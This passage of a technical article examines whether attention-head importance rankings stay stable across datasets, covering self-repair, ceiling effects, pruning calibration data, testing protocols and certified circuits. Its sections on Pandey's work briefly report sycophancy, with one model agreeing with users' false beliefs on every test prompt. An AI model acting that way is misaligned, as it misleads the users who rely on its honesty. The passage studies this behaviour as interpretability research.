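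### Heads that cover for each other

Removing one of two heads has no effect on a dataset where either head can supply the answer alone. If a second dataset contains inputs that only one of them can handle, that head will look important there and useless on the first, even if it does the same work on both.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, discovered this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. Three heads copy the correct name to the output in the name-completion task, but removing all three at once reduced the model's preference for the correct name by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Only four of the eight backup heads with the strongest direct influence after the removal had closely resembled the original three beforehand.

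They suggested that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, since *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that one attention layer could compensate for the loss of another in models trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, and defined self-repair as

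$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the raw score of the correct next token. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model compensates for the other 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. The parts of the model that compensated also changed between tokens. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most for one head on each token, and no neuron was on the list for more than 16% of the tokens.

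### Does compensation depend on the dataset?

Variation between tokens could average out over a large sample, so it doesn't necessarily mean variation between datasets. Rushing and Nanda mainly measured on one corpus, the Pile, so their results don't establish whether datasets differ. However, one of the mechanisms they found is a reason to expect systematic differences.

Before a model produces its output, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this step amplifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer of a model with no later components to respond, they derive

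$$\Delta\text{logit} = (c - 1)\,L + c\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

$L$ is the correct token's raw score before the removal, measured relative to the average token, and $c$ is the amplification. Suppose that $c$ is 1.02 and that removing a head lowers the raw score by 0.5 before amplification. If $L$ is 15 on one dataset and 5 on another, the score drops by 0.21 on the first and 0.41 on the second. The head would rank below a head with an uncompensated effect of 0.3 on the first dataset and above it on the second. If the amplification is similar on both, it will compensate more for the removal where the model gives the correct token a higher score.

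Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism could offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure only as a rough guide. The offset also depends on the intervention, since setting a head's output to zero can change the size of the stream more than replacing that output with realistic values does.

Which heads serve as backups may also depend on the data. Rushing and Nanda found that, on more general text, some of GPT-2's backup heads copied names even when no head had been removed. A head that is a backup on the name-completion dataset can therefore be a main head on other text. By contrast, they noticed little self-repair of induction heads, though they describe this as anecdotal.

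They argue that partial compensation shouldn't usually prevent researchers from finding the most important heads, because a few heads have much larger effects than the rest. Compensation is a bigger problem for heads near a cut-off, especially if some receive much more of it than others.

To test whether redundancy explains a change in rank, researchers can remove heads $i$ and $j$ separately and together on both datasets. With $\Delta$ now standing for the drop in performance, their interaction is

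$$\Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j$$

If two heads are interchangeable, removing either one alone causes no drop but removing both does, so their interaction is positive. If redundancy explains why a head matters on one dataset and not on another, the interaction should be larger on the dataset where the head looks unimportant. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, so the practical options are to test likely backups or to remove heads in groups. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* takes the second approach to study how models recover from damaged inputs. It disables random groups of four, six or eight heads in layers that have eight.

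### Too little room to show an effect

Removing a useful head may not change any answers on a dataset that a model finds very easy. Wang and colleagues' results can be used to estimate the size of this ceiling effect. On ordinary name-completion prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.55 in raw score. When an extra sentence repeated the correct name, the average margin fell to 1.23 and accuracy to 76.6%.

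If removing a head lowered the margin by the same amount on every prompt, and the margins were normally distributed, accuracy would change as follows.

| Prompts | Full model | Margin lowered by 0.3 | Margin lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Correct name repeated | 76.6% | 70.8% | 55.4% |

In a sample of 200 prompts from each dataset, the weaker of these two heads would change about one answer on the ordinary prompts and twelve on the harder ones. So its position in an accuracy ranking would be mostly noise on the ordinary prompts and much clearer on the harder ones.

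Gradient-based importance scores can have a similar problem. If the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token, its slope with respect to that token's logit is $-(1-p)$. The slope's magnitude is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Examples the model finds easy therefore contribute little to the ranking, even if the model relies heavily on the same heads to answer them.

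If a ceiling effect is the cause, a head's importance should be more similar on the two datasets when researchers measure the raw margin instead of accuracy or loss. They can also compare only examples with similar starting margins.

When a model performs near chance on a dataset, removing a head can't lower its accuracy much. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B during pretraining and found the effects of removing circuits hard to interpret, because accuracy was around chance for most of training. A more sensitive measure might show that a head still influences individual answers, but this wouldn't show that the head helps the model perform the task.

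Researchers often avoid this floor by leaving out tasks or prompts that the model gets wrong. Rai and colleagues included only tasks on which the model was reasonably accurate, and Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly. This filtering can introduce a new difference between datasets. If a model answers 99% of one dataset correctly and 60% of another, the filter keeps almost all of the first but mainly the easier prompts from the second.

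Dividing by the model's performance can also create apparent differences. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, divided by the size of the model's behaviour. On one example, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections but rose to about 80 for some larger circuits. Such extreme values usually occurred when the model's behaviour was close to zero. If the model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, unfaithfulness is 5. If they change by 0.50 and 0.40, unfaithfulness is only 0.2, although the gap is twice as large.

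Wu and colleagues found that importance was spread more evenly over the connections when the model's preference changed only a little between the two inputs, because the strongest connections lost more of their effect than the weak ones. If heads follow the same pattern, their importance scores will be closer together, with more near ties, on a dataset where the model has only weak preferences, even if the output measure has no upper or lower limit.

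## What happens when heads are removed using another dataset's ranking?

Researchers remove, or prune, heads to make a model smaller and faster. They rank the heads on a small set of text called calibration data, which often differs from the text the finished model will process. In OPT-66B, removing half of the heads by another task's ranking barely changed accuracy. The model may not have needed most of the removed heads, whichever heads the ranking selected, so this result doesn't show that the two tasks rank the heads alike.

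### Why a different ranking can work just as well

Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring heads first, which avoids testing every combination of heads. *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why this can work. When heads are removed from one layer, the loss rises by at most the sum of their scores plus a term that depends on the size of their outputs.

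Let $R_A$ be the heads that dataset A's ranking removes, $R_B$ the same number removed by B's own ranking, and $I_h^B$ a head's score on B. A rough guide to the extra cost on B of using A's ranking is then

$$\text{extra cost} \approx \sum_{h \in R_A} I_h^B - \sum_{h \in R_B} I_h^B$$

Heads removed under both rankings don't affect the difference in performance on B. That difference is small if the two sets of removed heads are nearly the same, but also if they differ only in heads with low scores on B.

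For example, suppose that the same 300 of a model's 1,000 heads matter on both datasets and the other 700 do nothing. Each dataset's ranking places those 700 at the bottom, in its own random order. If we remove the lowest 500 heads in each ranking, the two removed sets share about 357 heads, a Jaccard index of only 0.56, yet neither removal does any harm. Removing 500 heads at random would remove about 150 of the 300 that matter. Comparing the other dataset's ranking with random ones would therefore show that the two datasets' rankings agree on which heads matter, even though they differ on many of the heads to remove.

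### Removing heads at random

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed heads at random rather than by importance. They tested two translation models with 144 heads each, and BERT on four language tasks, and averaged the results of three random selections.

Removing 60% of the heads lowered the translation models' BLEU scores by at most 0.15. Removing 75% lowered them by 0.87 for English to Russian and 0.46 for English to German. In BERT, removing half of the heads lowered average accuracy from 89.9% to 89.0%, and removing 90% lowered it to 82.9%.

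If a model depended on just ten irreplaceable heads, removing half of its heads at random would spare all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. These models therefore had few irreplaceable heads, at least after the retraining that followed each removal. Budhraja and colleagues fine-tuned the translation models for 30 epochs and BERT for 10, which gave the surviving heads time to take over. The weights changed by similar amounts throughout the model, so no particular group of heads seems to have compensated for most of the loss.

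Retraining changes what the test measures. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) distinguishes a head's importance while the others stay fixed from its importance when they can adapt. It also points out that after enough retraining, the surviving heads may no longer correspond to the original ones. In BERT, Prasanna and colleagues found that before retraining, the high-scoring parts of the model performed considerably better than other parts of similar size. But many low-scoring parts also did well once the researchers reset them to their pretrained weights and fine-tuned them separately. So a ranking that matters a great deal when a model is used immediately can matter very little if the model is retrained first.

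Budhraja and colleagues also compared sparing the layers that earlier work had identified as important with pruning those layers most heavily. Across five pruning levels, the two strategies differed by 0.13 to 0.40 BLEU, and sparing the important layers was better at only three. This is weak evidence against head rankings, because they still chose the heads within each layer at random.

Which layers the removed heads come from can still matter. Removing every head in BERT's middle six layers left an average accuracy of 86.4%, compared with 89.0% after removing the same number at random from the whole model. A ranking whose lowest-ranked heads are mostly in the middle layers could therefore do worse than a random one.

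The random selections in a transfer test should therefore remove as many heads from each layer as the other dataset's ranking does, and be followed by the same retraining. If they perform as well as that ranking, its success is almost no evidence that the two datasets' rankings agree.

### Comparing the removed parts directly

A more direct approach is to compare which parts each dataset's ranking removes. Prasanna and colleagues did this for BERT and found that the surviving parts differed considerably between tasks. Related tasks didn't consistently share more of them than unrelated tasks did.

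*DRPruning* (2024) pruned a language model to 1.3 billion parameters six times, using three schedules for mixing the training data and two random seeds. Models with the same schedule but different seeds agreed on whether to keep or remove a head 68.9% of the time, and models with different schedules agreed 70.5% of the time. Changing the schedule therefore caused no more disagreement than changing the seed, although a new schedule is a milder change than a new corpus.

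*Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor* (2024) compared selections of single weights rather than heads. It removed half of LLaMA-2-7B's weights using general, medical or legal text. The paper describes the selections as quite different, because the weights kept for both of two domains made up as little as 35% of a matrix. However, if each selection keeps half of the weights in a matrix, identical selections would share 50% of the matrix and unrelated ones 25%. An overlap of 35% therefore means that 70% of the weights kept for one domain are also kept for the other. The two selections also agree on 70% of all keep-or-remove decisions, about the same as for the heads in *DRPruning*.

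### One model, two opposite mistakes

In *GRASPrune*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) varied the calibration corpus for a newer method that removes both attention heads and feed-forward channels. The method removes heads in groups that share keys and values, but in LLaMA-2-7B each group is a single head. It learns a score for every head and channel without changing the model's weights, then keeps the highest-scoring ones that fit within a given size. It can then rescale the outputs of the remaining heads and channels to repair some of the damage.

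The researchers removed 20% of LLaMA-2-7B's parameters, then measured its average accuracy on five general benchmarks and its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. In the first test, they chose what to remove using each of three corpora in turn. In the second, they kept one selection and changed only the corpus used for rescaling. PTB is the Penn Treebank, a corpus of mostly newspaper text.

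| Corpus | New selection: accuracy | New selection: PTB perplexity | Same selection, rescaled: accuracy | Same selection, rescaled: PTB perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 0.621 | 63.8 | 0.614 | 48.2 |
| PTB | 0.594 | 12.0 | 0.586 | 14.9 |
| C4 | 0.608 | 43.9 | 0.612 | 42.5 |

Wang and colleagues infer that the ranking is reasonably stable because accuracy in the first test ranged only from 0.594 to 0.621. But they compared the pruned models' performance, not which parts were selected. The first test seems to have involved no rescaling, since its WikiText-2 results match those the paper reports without it. If so, the three models differ only in which parts were kept. Their perplexities on PTB differ by a factor of five, so the selections must differ in ways that matter for that text. Similar accuracy therefore does not show that the rankings agree.

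In the second test, the same heads were selected with every corpus, so the calibration data changed the model only through the rescaling. Accuracy still varied by 0.028, about as much as in the first test, and perplexity on PTB varied by a factor of three. Someone who saw only these results might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the corpora had led to different heads being selected.

The differences in accuracy also look larger relative to the loss from pruning. The full model scored 0.690, so pruning lowered accuracy by 0.069 with WikiText-2 and by 0.096 with PTB, about 40% more. It is unclear how much of this difference came from heads, because about two-thirds of the prunable parameters were in the feed-forward channels.

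### Removing whole attention layers

*Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found even less dependence on the corpus, but for entire attention layers rather than individual heads. Each layer's score was how much it increased the entropy (the spread and unpredictability) of the model's internal values. The scores followed similar patterns on general web text, Wikipedia, medical text and legal text. When 12 of the 32 attention layers were removed from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, accuracy was also similar whichever corpus the scores came from.

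This is better evidence than accuracy alone because the researchers also compared the scores. But a layer's score can stay the same while the ranking of its heads changes. The scores also fell with depth on all four corpora, so pruning by any corpus's scores would tend to remove deeper layers first.

The test on Llama may have been particularly insensitive. With 12 layers removed, the entropy score and an older score based on cosine similarity gave identical results on all 11 benchmarks, so they almost certainly removed the same layers. If changing the scoring method made no difference at this level, it isn't surprising that changing the corpus made little difference. With 16 layers removed, the two scores led to average accuracies of 0.478 and 0.435, so a test at that level might have shown more differences between corpora.

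The choice of layers isn't always so stable. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compared the layers that seven search algorithms removed when given the same calibration objective. The average Jaccard index between their selections was between 0.47 and 0.67, depending on the objective and the number of layers removed. The paper argues that the calibration objective matters more than the search algorithm, which suggests that several different sets of layers can be about equally good to remove.

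### What the average leaves out

Yang and colleagues used benchmarks that cover common sense, science, general knowledge and reading, but not writing code or solving mathematical problems step by step. They acknowledge that highly specialised tasks need more study. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* that omitting such tasks makes pruning look much less sensitive to calibration data than it is.

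They compared 15 calibration sources, along with several mixtures, for methods that remove single weights. One method, Wanda, scores a weight $W_{ij}$ by its size times the size of the activations $X_j$ it multiplies:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

The calibration data supply the activations. The other method, SparseGPT, also uses the data to adjust the remaining weights. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's original performance that remained after SparseGPT removed 60% of the weights. MetaMath is a set of mathematical problems, and the balanced mixture has equal parts of general, common-sense, code and mathematical text.

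| Calibration data | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Balanced mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

The choice of data hardly seems to matter on the common-sense benchmarks, but on code the model calibrated on web text retains almost none of its original performance, while the one calibrated on the mixture retains about half. Xu and colleagues contrast a spread of 2.85 points of accuracy on common sense with a gap on code of 51.9 points, measured in per cent of original performance. The contrast is almost as large on a single scale. In the table, the common-sense figures span 3.5 points.

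Averaging over more benchmarks doesn't fully solve the problem, because gains on some can cancel losses on others. With Wanda, four of the sources had overall averages within 0.92 points of each other, but their scores differed by 7.2 points on general tasks, 7.1 on code and 5.7 on mathematics.

The objection is a convincing criticism of average scores, but it doesn't show that different corpora rank attention heads differently. Xu and colleagues removed individual weights rather than whole heads, and part of the gap could come from SparseGPT's adjustment of the remaining weights. The best and worst sources they highlight differed overall by 18.8 points with SparseGPT but only 4.4 with Wanda, which doesn't adjust the remaining weights.

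Head pruning may raise the same concern. When Wang and colleagues removed 20% of LLaMA-2-7B's parameters, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.146 to zero. The five benchmarks they used to compare corpora would not have shown this drop, but GSM8K could not have shown which corpus was best if every version of the model scored zero.

The choice of benchmarks can also make older results look more stable. In *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024) used Wanda to remove half of the individual weights in Llama 2-Chat 7B. Across four pretraining corpora, average accuracy ranged from 0.362 to 0.382. One of their nine benchmarks, WinoGrande, has two answer options, and even the full model scored only 0.512 on it, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Pruning therefore couldn't lower that score much with any corpus, and including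 the benchmark made the averages more alike. When they removed 70% of the weights, the averages ranged from 0.116 to 0.171, and accuracy on one inference task ranged from 0.069 to 0.325.

*Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025), which also uses Wanda, found similar differences between tasks. Across nine calibration sets, accuracy was stable on science questions and on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but varied considerably on sentiment. Pruning could therefore seem robust or fragile depending on which of these tasks is tested.

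### What to check before deployment

If the deployment data differ from the calibration data, it is worth comparing three versions of the pruned model on held-out deployment data:

- one pruned with the original calibration ranking
- one pruned with a ranking from deployment data
- several pruned at random, with the same number of heads removed from each layer

All the pruned versions need the same retraining and rescaling, on the same text. If the versions pruned with the original and deployment rankings perform equally well and both beat the random versions, the original ranking is good enough for this use, even if it orders the heads differently. If the random versions do just as well, the choice of heads hardly matters at this pruning level. If only the version pruned with the deployment ranking does well, the original calibration data lacked something the model needs.

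Practitioners should report each capability separately, as a share of the full model's performance, because even a rare type of request can determine which calibration data are best. In Xu and colleagues' results, web text preserved general ability 1.1 points better than the balanced mixture, but the mixture preserved coding ability 51.9 points better. If these results carried over to a model that handled only these two kinds of request, the mixture would be better once code made up more than about 2% of requests.

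The comparison also needs to cover the planned pruning level and one slightly above it. The balanced mixture's advantage over web text grew from 4.6 points when 30% of the weights were removed to 18.8 points when 60% were. Choi and colleagues found that accuracy can fall sharply once head pruning passes a certain level, so a model that seems safe on the calibration data may be close to a steep drop in accuracy on other data.

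Calibrating on deployment data is a sensible starting point, but Bandari and colleagues found that a task's own data didn't necessarily preserve performance on that task better than general pretraining text did. The format of the calibration data also mattered. Filling each sequence with solved mathematics problems, instead of one unanswered problem followed by padding, raised average accuracy by 0.175, far more than the difference between pretraining corpora at 50% pruning. Some of that gain may have come from having more text.

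## How should stability be tested before a claim about model structure?

A claim that certain heads perform a task also covers untested inputs, so the dataset used to rank the heads can't support it alone. The eight steps below test whether the claim holds more widely. The quick checks for noise come first, because comparing datasets is pointless if the rankings are too noisy.

### 1. State the claim and the inputs it covers

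Before computing a ranking, researchers should write down the model, task, kinds of text and prompt format that the claim covers, and what result would count against it. Otherwise, if the rankings agree on three of five datasets, they can easily redefine the task afterwards as whatever those three have in common.

What to measure also depends on how the claim is worded. The claim "These are the 100 most important heads" requires measuring how much the top-100 lists from different datasets overlap. Testing "The model relies on these heads" takes an intervention, and this claim can be true even if another dataset ranks other heads higher.

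The claim should name the model because results from one model don't always hold in another, even within the same family. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the heads selected with ordinal questions at the question words had a larger effect than masking any of the random sets, but Kadir and Sonntag found no such effect in the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B.

### 2. Fix the weights, the prompt and the score

Any of these can change the ranking of the heads even when the data stays the same, so a comparison between datasets has to hold all three constant. It should also use the same number of examples from each dataset.

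A result can depend on the method even when the method is the same for every dataset. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with other settings, such as a different intervention strength, and disclosing when a mechanism appears under only one of them. For head rankings, this means repeating the whole comparison with another reasonable score, applied to every dataset.

### 3. Measure the split-half ceiling

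Without a ceiling, we can't tell whether low overlap between two datasets is just sampling noise. The ceiling from a single split can be too high or too low by chance, so Kadir and Sonntag averaged over 200 random splits. Each dataset needs its own ceiling, because one may give noisier scores than another.

The halves should also be independent. If sentences from one article end up in both halves, the ceiling will be too high, so it is better to split by article, template or patient than by sentence. If the ceiling is low, the next step is to collect more data before comparing datasets.

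### 4. Bootstrap the whole comparison

The ceiling is an average and doesn't show how uncertain the overlap between datasets is. To estimate that uncertainty, researchers can bootstrap each dataset and recompute the overlap for each resample. They can also count how often each head makes the top 100. A head that does so in 99 of 100 resamples is much safer to name in a paper than one that does so in 55.

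The data should be split in half before bootstrapping, with resampling done inside each half. Splitting a bootstrap sample instead can put copies of the same example in both halves and inflate the ceiling. Resampling also adds noise to rankings that are already noisy, which tends to lower their overlap. The spread of the bootstrap results is therefore more useful than their average, and the original samples give a better estimate of the overlap.

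### 5. Compare several datasets for each task

Suppose the head rankings from one sentiment dataset and one translation dataset barely overlap. The model might use different heads for the two tasks, but rankings from two sentiment datasets might differ just as much. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need several datasets per task, so they can compare the overlap within tasks with the overlap between tasks.

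Three datasets for each of two tasks give six pairs within tasks and nine between them. These 15 pairs aren't independent, because they come from only six rankings. A permutation test accounts for this by dividing the six datasets into two groups of three in every possible way and checking how often the gap between within-group and between-group agreement is at least as large as it is for the real tasks. There are only 10 such divisions, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. With four datasets per task there are 35, and the minimum is about 0.03.

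Agreement between a few datasets is limited evidence of stability. Suppose heads chosen on one dataset are tested on two others. Heads that would fail on 78% of all datasets for the task still have about a 5% chance of passing both tests. With ten tests, heads that would fail on 26% of datasets have about the same chance of passing them all. These figures assume that the datasets are a random sample of those the claim covers, but researchers usually pick well-known benchmarks that resemble one another.

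Pandey ranked heads on questions from TriviaQA, then repeated the analysis on Natural Questions. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B, the head scores on the two datasets correlated at about 0.99, both for sycophancy and for judging true and false statements. But both datasets consist of short factual questions, so the result is much weaker evidence that the same heads matter when a user pushes a false belief over a long conversation than it is for questions like these.

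### 6. Sweep the list length

Overlap can change a lot with $k$, so a researcher who tries several values and reports only one can make agreement look much higher or lower. The researcher should state the main value of $k$ in the original claim and report the results for other values alongside it. The ceiling and the overlap expected by chance also change with $k$, so both need to be determined for each value.

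Interventions need the same sweep. Kadir and Sonntag masked different numbers of the heads they had found on comics, using referring questions and attention from the question words:

| Heads masked | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 140 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the correct answer | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.160 |

At every size, these heads had a larger effect than every random set, so the conclusion that the model uses them doesn't depend on $k$. The size of the effect varies with $k$, though, and testing only 60 heads would have made them look much less important than testing 140.

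### 7. Compare with layer-matched random heads

Two rankings can share heads just because they favour the same layers. The layer-matched overlap corrects for this. For the same reason, an intervention needs a control that uses random sets with the same number of heads from each layer.

The number of random sets depends on how many tests the study runs. With $R$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(R+1)$. To pass a simple correction for $T$ tests at the 5% level, this has to be at most $0.05/T$, so

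$$R \ge 20T - 1$$

A single test needs at least 19 random sets, and 12 tests need 239 for each.

Matching the random heads to the chosen ones on a property that the score favours can also help. Kadir and Sonntag repeated their masking test with random heads that matched the chosen ones in layer and in how much they attended to images. The chosen sets that had beaten the ordinary controls also beat these, so a general tendency to attend to images doesn't explain their effect.

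### 8. Intervene on a dataset that didn't choose the heads

Some heads rank highly by luck. If 1,000 heads have no real effect and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, the top-ranked head will score about 3.2 on the data used to choose it, but zero on average on new data. Testing the top heads on the same examples used to rank them would therefore exaggerate their importance.

The new dataset must also be able to show an effect. Kadir and Sonntag built one test from MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams. On a sample of 40 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 82.5% correctly with the real images and 85% with a blank grey one. Masking its visual heads on those questions could easily have no effect even if the model needs them elsewhere. Pandey had a similar problem with Qwen3-8B, which agreed with the user's false belief on every test prompt, so no intervention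 could make it agree more often.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model has 1,152 heads, and each ranking gives a list of the top 100. For both dataset A and dataset B, the lists from two halves of the same dataset share 90 heads. Lists from half of A and half of B share 60. Layer-matched random sets share 20, compared with about 9 for random sets that ignore layers.

$$\frac{60 - 20}{90 - 20} = 0.57$$

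The score is 0 if the datasets agree only as much as expected from their important heads being concentrated in the same layers, and 1 if they agree as well as two halves of one dataset. A score of 0.57 means that a little over half of the possible agreement between those two points remains when the dataset changes. Of the 40 heads on A's list that are missing from B's, about 10 would also be missing from the list for a new sample of A, so the change of dataset accounts for roughly 30.

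A paper has to say which measure it used, because the figure depends on the unit, and the same calculation with Jaccard indices gives 0.45. The figure is also different from the share of heads in common, which is 60%.

The calculation also doesn't include any uncertainty. If the bootstrap gave an overlap between datasets of 54 to 66 heads, the result would range from 0.49 to 0.66, even with the ceiling and the random overlap fixed. The random overlap may also be higher for two halves of one dataset than for two different datasets, because the halves' lists come from almost the same layers. If it were 25 instead of 20 for the halves, the result would be 0.62.

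Subtracting the layer-matched overlap also removes agreement between datasets about which layers matter. If heads in the middle layers are more important on both datasets, that is a finding about the model, though not about particular heads.

Finally, the formula doesn't account for how far the 40 missing heads fell in the ranking. Researchers should check their new ranks, then test the 60 shared heads by intervention, because the overlap can't show whether the model relies on them.

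### Does a Jaccard index above 0.8 make a result stable?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. They say that a principled threshold needs wider discussion, but a fixed number does prevent researchers from adjusting the threshold after seeing their results. A Jaccard index of 0.8 requires more than 80% overlap, since two lists of equal length must share 89% of their items to reach it.

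However, how strict the threshold is depends on the length of the lists. If two top-nine lists differ by one head, their index is exactly 0.8, so they don't pass. Two top-100 lists can differ by 11 heads and still pass. If each list contains the 90% of heads kept after light pruning, even two unrelated rankings would have an index of about 0.82, which is enough to pass.

The index also depends on the type of score. Split halves of the visual-head data give indices of 0.92 to 0.98, although masking the heads in some of the resulting lists had no detectable effect on the model. A noisier causal score could have an index below 0.8 and still be useful for identifying heads that the model needs. Using more examples also usually raises the index without any change in the model, so a high index shows that the list is precise but not that it applies to other data.

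Different stability measures can give very different results for the same rankings. In Llama-3.3-70B, the heads' scores for judging true and false statements correlated at about 0.99 between Pandey's two question sets, but the top-72 lists shared 57 heads, a Jaccard index of 0.66. This compares two datasets rather than bootstrap samples, but it shows why a threshold chosen for one measure can't be used for another.

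Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their index treats every connection as equally important, which could hide a stable core surrounded by weaker connections that come and go. A weighted version would reveal such a core. If $s_h$ and $s'_h$ are a head's scores in the two lists, with zero for a head that isn't on the list, then

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_h \min(s_h, s'_h)}{\sum_h \max(s_h, s'_h)}$$

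Suppose two top-ten lists share five heads that score 10 each, and each list also has five heads of its own that score 1 each. The ordinary index is 0.33 and the weighted one is 0.83.

A low index can result from noise, which more data would reduce. It can also occur because several different circuits explain the behaviour equally well, and no amount of data would change that. Méloux and colleagues point out that instability is consistent with this second cause but doesn't prove it, and they suggest reporting a distribution over possible circuits instead of looking for a single true one.

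For head rankings, it makes more sense to choose a threshold for each study in advance, based on the length of the list, the overlap expected by chance and how much the rankings can disagree before the claim no longer holds.

### What does a certified circuit guarantee?

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) replace the empirical threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure works with any method that uses a dataset to select model components. For image recognition, they started with 50 images of one class, such as crocodiles. They deleted each image with a probability of 0.6, selected a circuit using the remaining images, and repeated both steps 1,000 times with new random deletions.

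A component enters the certified circuit if the method selects it in more than 95% of runs, after allowing for the uncertainty of using 1,000 runs. If the method selects it in fewer than 5%, the procedure certifies that it doesn't belong. Components in between are undecided and stay out of the circuit.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 images. In the 60% of runs that delete this image, the replacement makes no difference, so it can change the selection in at most 40% of runs. A component selected in more than 95% of runs before the replacement is therefore still selected in more than 55% afterwards, which is a majority. With deletion probability $p$, all of $r$ edited examples are deleted together in a share $p^r$ of runs. A component with a threshold of $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as

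$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, $r$ is 1. The main image results are therefore guaranteed to be stable when one image is added to, removed from or replaced in the set of 50.

The paper's theorem states that a certified component would be certified again on the edited dataset, but the proof shows only that most runs would still select it. A component selected in 56% of the new runs would meet that condition, but the procedure would class it as undecided. Someone who repeated the certification after one edit could therefore get a different circuit.

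Anani and colleagues also ran the procedure 40 times with different random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet classes. The circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable classes. This shows that 1,000 runs are enough for a repeatable vote. It doesn't show that new crocodile images would give the same circuit, because all 40 repeats used the same images. These circuits consist of channels in image-recognition networks rather than attention heads, although the procedure could be applied to heads.

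Guarantees that cover more edits require deleting much more of the data. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, one setting covers up to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. It deletes each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average and none in about 37% of runs. The outcome must then depend heavily on how the software handles an empty dataset.

A new corpus usually replaces every example, which is far more than one edit in 50. Extending the guarantee to cover this wouldn't help, because a circuit that was certain to stay the same after every example was replaced would also stay the same with examples of a completely different task. It couldn't depend on the data at all.

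Researchers should therefore measure whether a circuit carries over to a new distribution. When Anani and colleagues repeated the circuit search on unusual or distorted images, certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet counterparts than ordinary circuits did with theirs. This is evidence that removing undecided components helps.

The accuracy results for certified circuits are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers misclassify them, the certified circuits scored 94%, ordinary circuits 60% and the full network 7%. However, each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always predicted "crocodile" would score 100%.

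### Which results permit which claims?

In the table, "high" means close to the split-half ceiling and "low" means close to the layer-matched random overlap, except in the first column, where the same words describe the ceiling itself.

| Halves of one dataset | Datasets for one task | Different tasks | Removing the heads on unseen data | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Results vary with the sample | Noisy estimate: no claim about particular heads |
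| High | Low | Low | Harms performance on new examples from the same source, but not on other datasets | Dataset-specific role |
| High | High | Low | Harms performance on several datasets for the task, but not on other tasks | Task-specific role |
| High | High | High | Harms performance on every task tested | Core shared by those tasks |

For a shared core, the overlap should also be higher than with an unrelated task.

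Real results often fall between the rows. The invented score of 0.57 would support a claim that the two datasets share some of their important heads, if removing the shared heads harms performance on both. A claim that the other 40 heads have a dataset-specific role would need a separate test showing that they matter on one dataset and not on the other.

The ranking and the intervention can also conflict, as they did for sycophancy and true-or-false judgements in Gemma-2-2B. Those results support only the claim that the shared heads respond to both tasks, not that both tasks depend on them. If the rankings barely overlap but the heads from one dataset work just as well on another, several sets of heads can probably perform the task, and it would be wrong to call either set "the" heads for it.

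### Why a stable ranking doesn't show what a head computes

An importance score reduces what a head does to one number. Pandey's score, for example, is the length of the difference between a head's average outputs on two kinds of prompt. If that difference is $(5, 0)$ on one task and $(0, 5)$ on another, the head scores 5 on both, even though the two differences are orthogonal.

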